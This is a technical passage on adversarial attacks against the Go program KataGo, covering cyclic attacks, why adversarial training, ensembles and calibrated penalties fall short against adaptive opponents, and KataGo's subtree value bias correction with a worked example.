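All rows but the first show cyclic attacks. The first row shows a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from a recent cyclic one to the training data. By May 2024, the first attack's win rate had dropped from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic one's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. But another round of training produced the new cyclic adversary in the second and third rows, which uses a larger, oblong ring.

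The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary trained from an early starting point against the nine-round victim won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Any fixed attack is also easy to defend against, but none of the defended programs could withstand an adversary that adapted to it. Tseng and colleagues mention a similar result from concurrent work on ResTNet, a network that combines convolutions with a transformer. It was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on a set of cyclic positions, but still vulnerable.

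Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues tested a search that subtracts a penalty during backup. Whether such a search would do better depends on how high its uncertainty signal would be on cyclic positions, and their results allow some guesses.

An ensemble would probably miss much of the danger. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, 3.5% against ELF OpenGo (another strong Go program) and 2.5% against the vision transformer. These rates are low, but an opponent that loses to amateurs should win no games against these programs. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the method from the game records and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Networks with different weights, training runs and architectures share the weakness, so five networks trained in the same way are unlikely to disagree about it reliably.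 The low win rates suggest they may still disagree in individual positions, since an attack tuned to one network rarely works on another.

A penalty for novelty would fall on nearly all moves alike, even though large rings are rare in normal games. The adversary plays strangely from the opening onwards, so most continuations lead to unfamiliar positions. The signal weakens further once KataGo has trained on many rings. A new variant of the ring is then no longer very unusual, but the network may still misjudge it.

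### Why average calibration is not enough

An evaluator is well calibrated if positions it scores at 0.95 are won 95% of the time. Suppose a developer checks 100,000 such positions and finds 95,000 wins, but 100 of the positions are traps, all of them lost. The other positions then have a win rate of 95.1%, and the developer sees no sign of trouble. A random sample of 1,000 of these positions would include one trap on average.

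Those traps would hardly matter in ordinary play. But an opponent that knows how to reach them can make them the normal case, and against this opponent a position the program scores at 0.95 is a certain loss. This can happen without any change to the evaluator, because calibration is an average over a set of positions and the opponent changes which positions come up.

A calibrated uncertainty signal has the same weakness. If a developer sets β so that the penalty covers the true error in 99.9% of positions, an opponent can look for the remaining 0.1%. If the opponent raises the share of traps among moves the evaluator is confident about from 1% to 50%, a penalty that helped in testing can do harm.

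Search also selects overrated positions, through the optimizer's curse, but it does so as a side effect of looking for good moves, whereas the adversary received a reward for every game in which it found one. Training also specialized the adversary against the network it faced. The passing attack won more than 99% of its games against the latest KataGo network but about 22% against an older, weaker one.

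Testing on the adversary's own games would show the developer the evaluator's true error in those games. But if the developer then changes the penalty, an attacker can train against the new version. The histories of the three defences suggest that stopping a known attack is easier than withstanding a new one trained against the changed program.

### Correcting the error instead

A penalty uses an estimate of how large an error might be. If the search has already revealed an evaluator error in a similar position, it can also use the direction of that error to correct the evaluation. KataGo does this during search with *subtree value bias correction*, which corrects recurring local errors.

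Let *v(n)* be the network's value for node *n*, and let *c* run over its children, with averages *Q(c)* and visit counts *N(c)*. For every node with at least one child, the program computes the difference between the network's value and the average found below:

$$e(n)=v(n)-\frac{\sum_c N(c)\,Q(c)}{\sum_c N(c)}.$$

It sorts nodes into groups. Two nodes belong to the same group *B* if the same player has just moved, the last two moves were on the same points, and the 5×5 area around the last move looks the same, including which stones the opponent could capture at once. (A ban on retaking a stone also has to match.) If *m(n)* is the total number of visits to the children of *n*, the group's average error is

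$$b(B)=\frac{\sum_{n\in B} m(n)^{\alpha}\,e(n)}{\sum_{n\in B} m(n)^{\alpha}},$$

and the search replaces *v(n)* with *v(n)* − λ*b(B)* for every node in the group. The backup then averages these corrected values as usual. KataGo's documentation gives λ = 0.35 and α = 0.8 for the version that gained 30 to 60 Elo. In the May 2024 version of *gtp_example.cfg*, the default values are 0.45 and 0.85.

Suppose the same local tactic turns up in three branches. In the first, the network gives the starting position 0.80, but 100 visits to later positions average 0.40, an error of 0.40. In the second, it gives 0.70 and 32 later visits average 0.60, an error of 0.10. With α = 0.8, these errors have weights of 39.8 and 16, so the group's average error is 0.31. When the search reaches the tactic in the third branch and the network returns 0.75, the program subtracts 0.35 × 0.31 = 0.11 and records 0.64.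 If further search of the first two branches changes the average error, the program updates the correction in the third the next time a visit passes through it.

Unlike a penalty, the correction would have raised the third branch if the later positions had turned out better than the network's value. The program also keeps the network's evaluation of the rest of the board, because it carries over only the error in that value. That may explain why the method works while older Go heuristics, which copied whole values between branches, no longer help.

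As with any comparison against deeper search, the correction is zero where the evaluator makes the same error on the deeper positions. Even if the search finds a refutation in one branch of the lost line scored at 0.95, the correction may still be small. Suppose a group has ten nodes with equal visits, and the search has found the refutation below only one of them, where the average has dropped to 0.05. The group's average error is 0.09, so the correction lowers the other nine nodes only from 0.95 to 0.92.

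The program's grouping method also suits cyclic positions poorly, because the danger to a ring depends on stones spread over much of the board, while the method uses only a 5×5 area and the last two moves. Positions with the same misjudged ring will therefore often fall into different groups, and an error that the search finds in one group will not be used to correct the others. Tseng and colleagues evaluated victims with the correction switched on at the stronger setting of 0.45, and the cyclic adversary still won most of its games at 4,096 visits.
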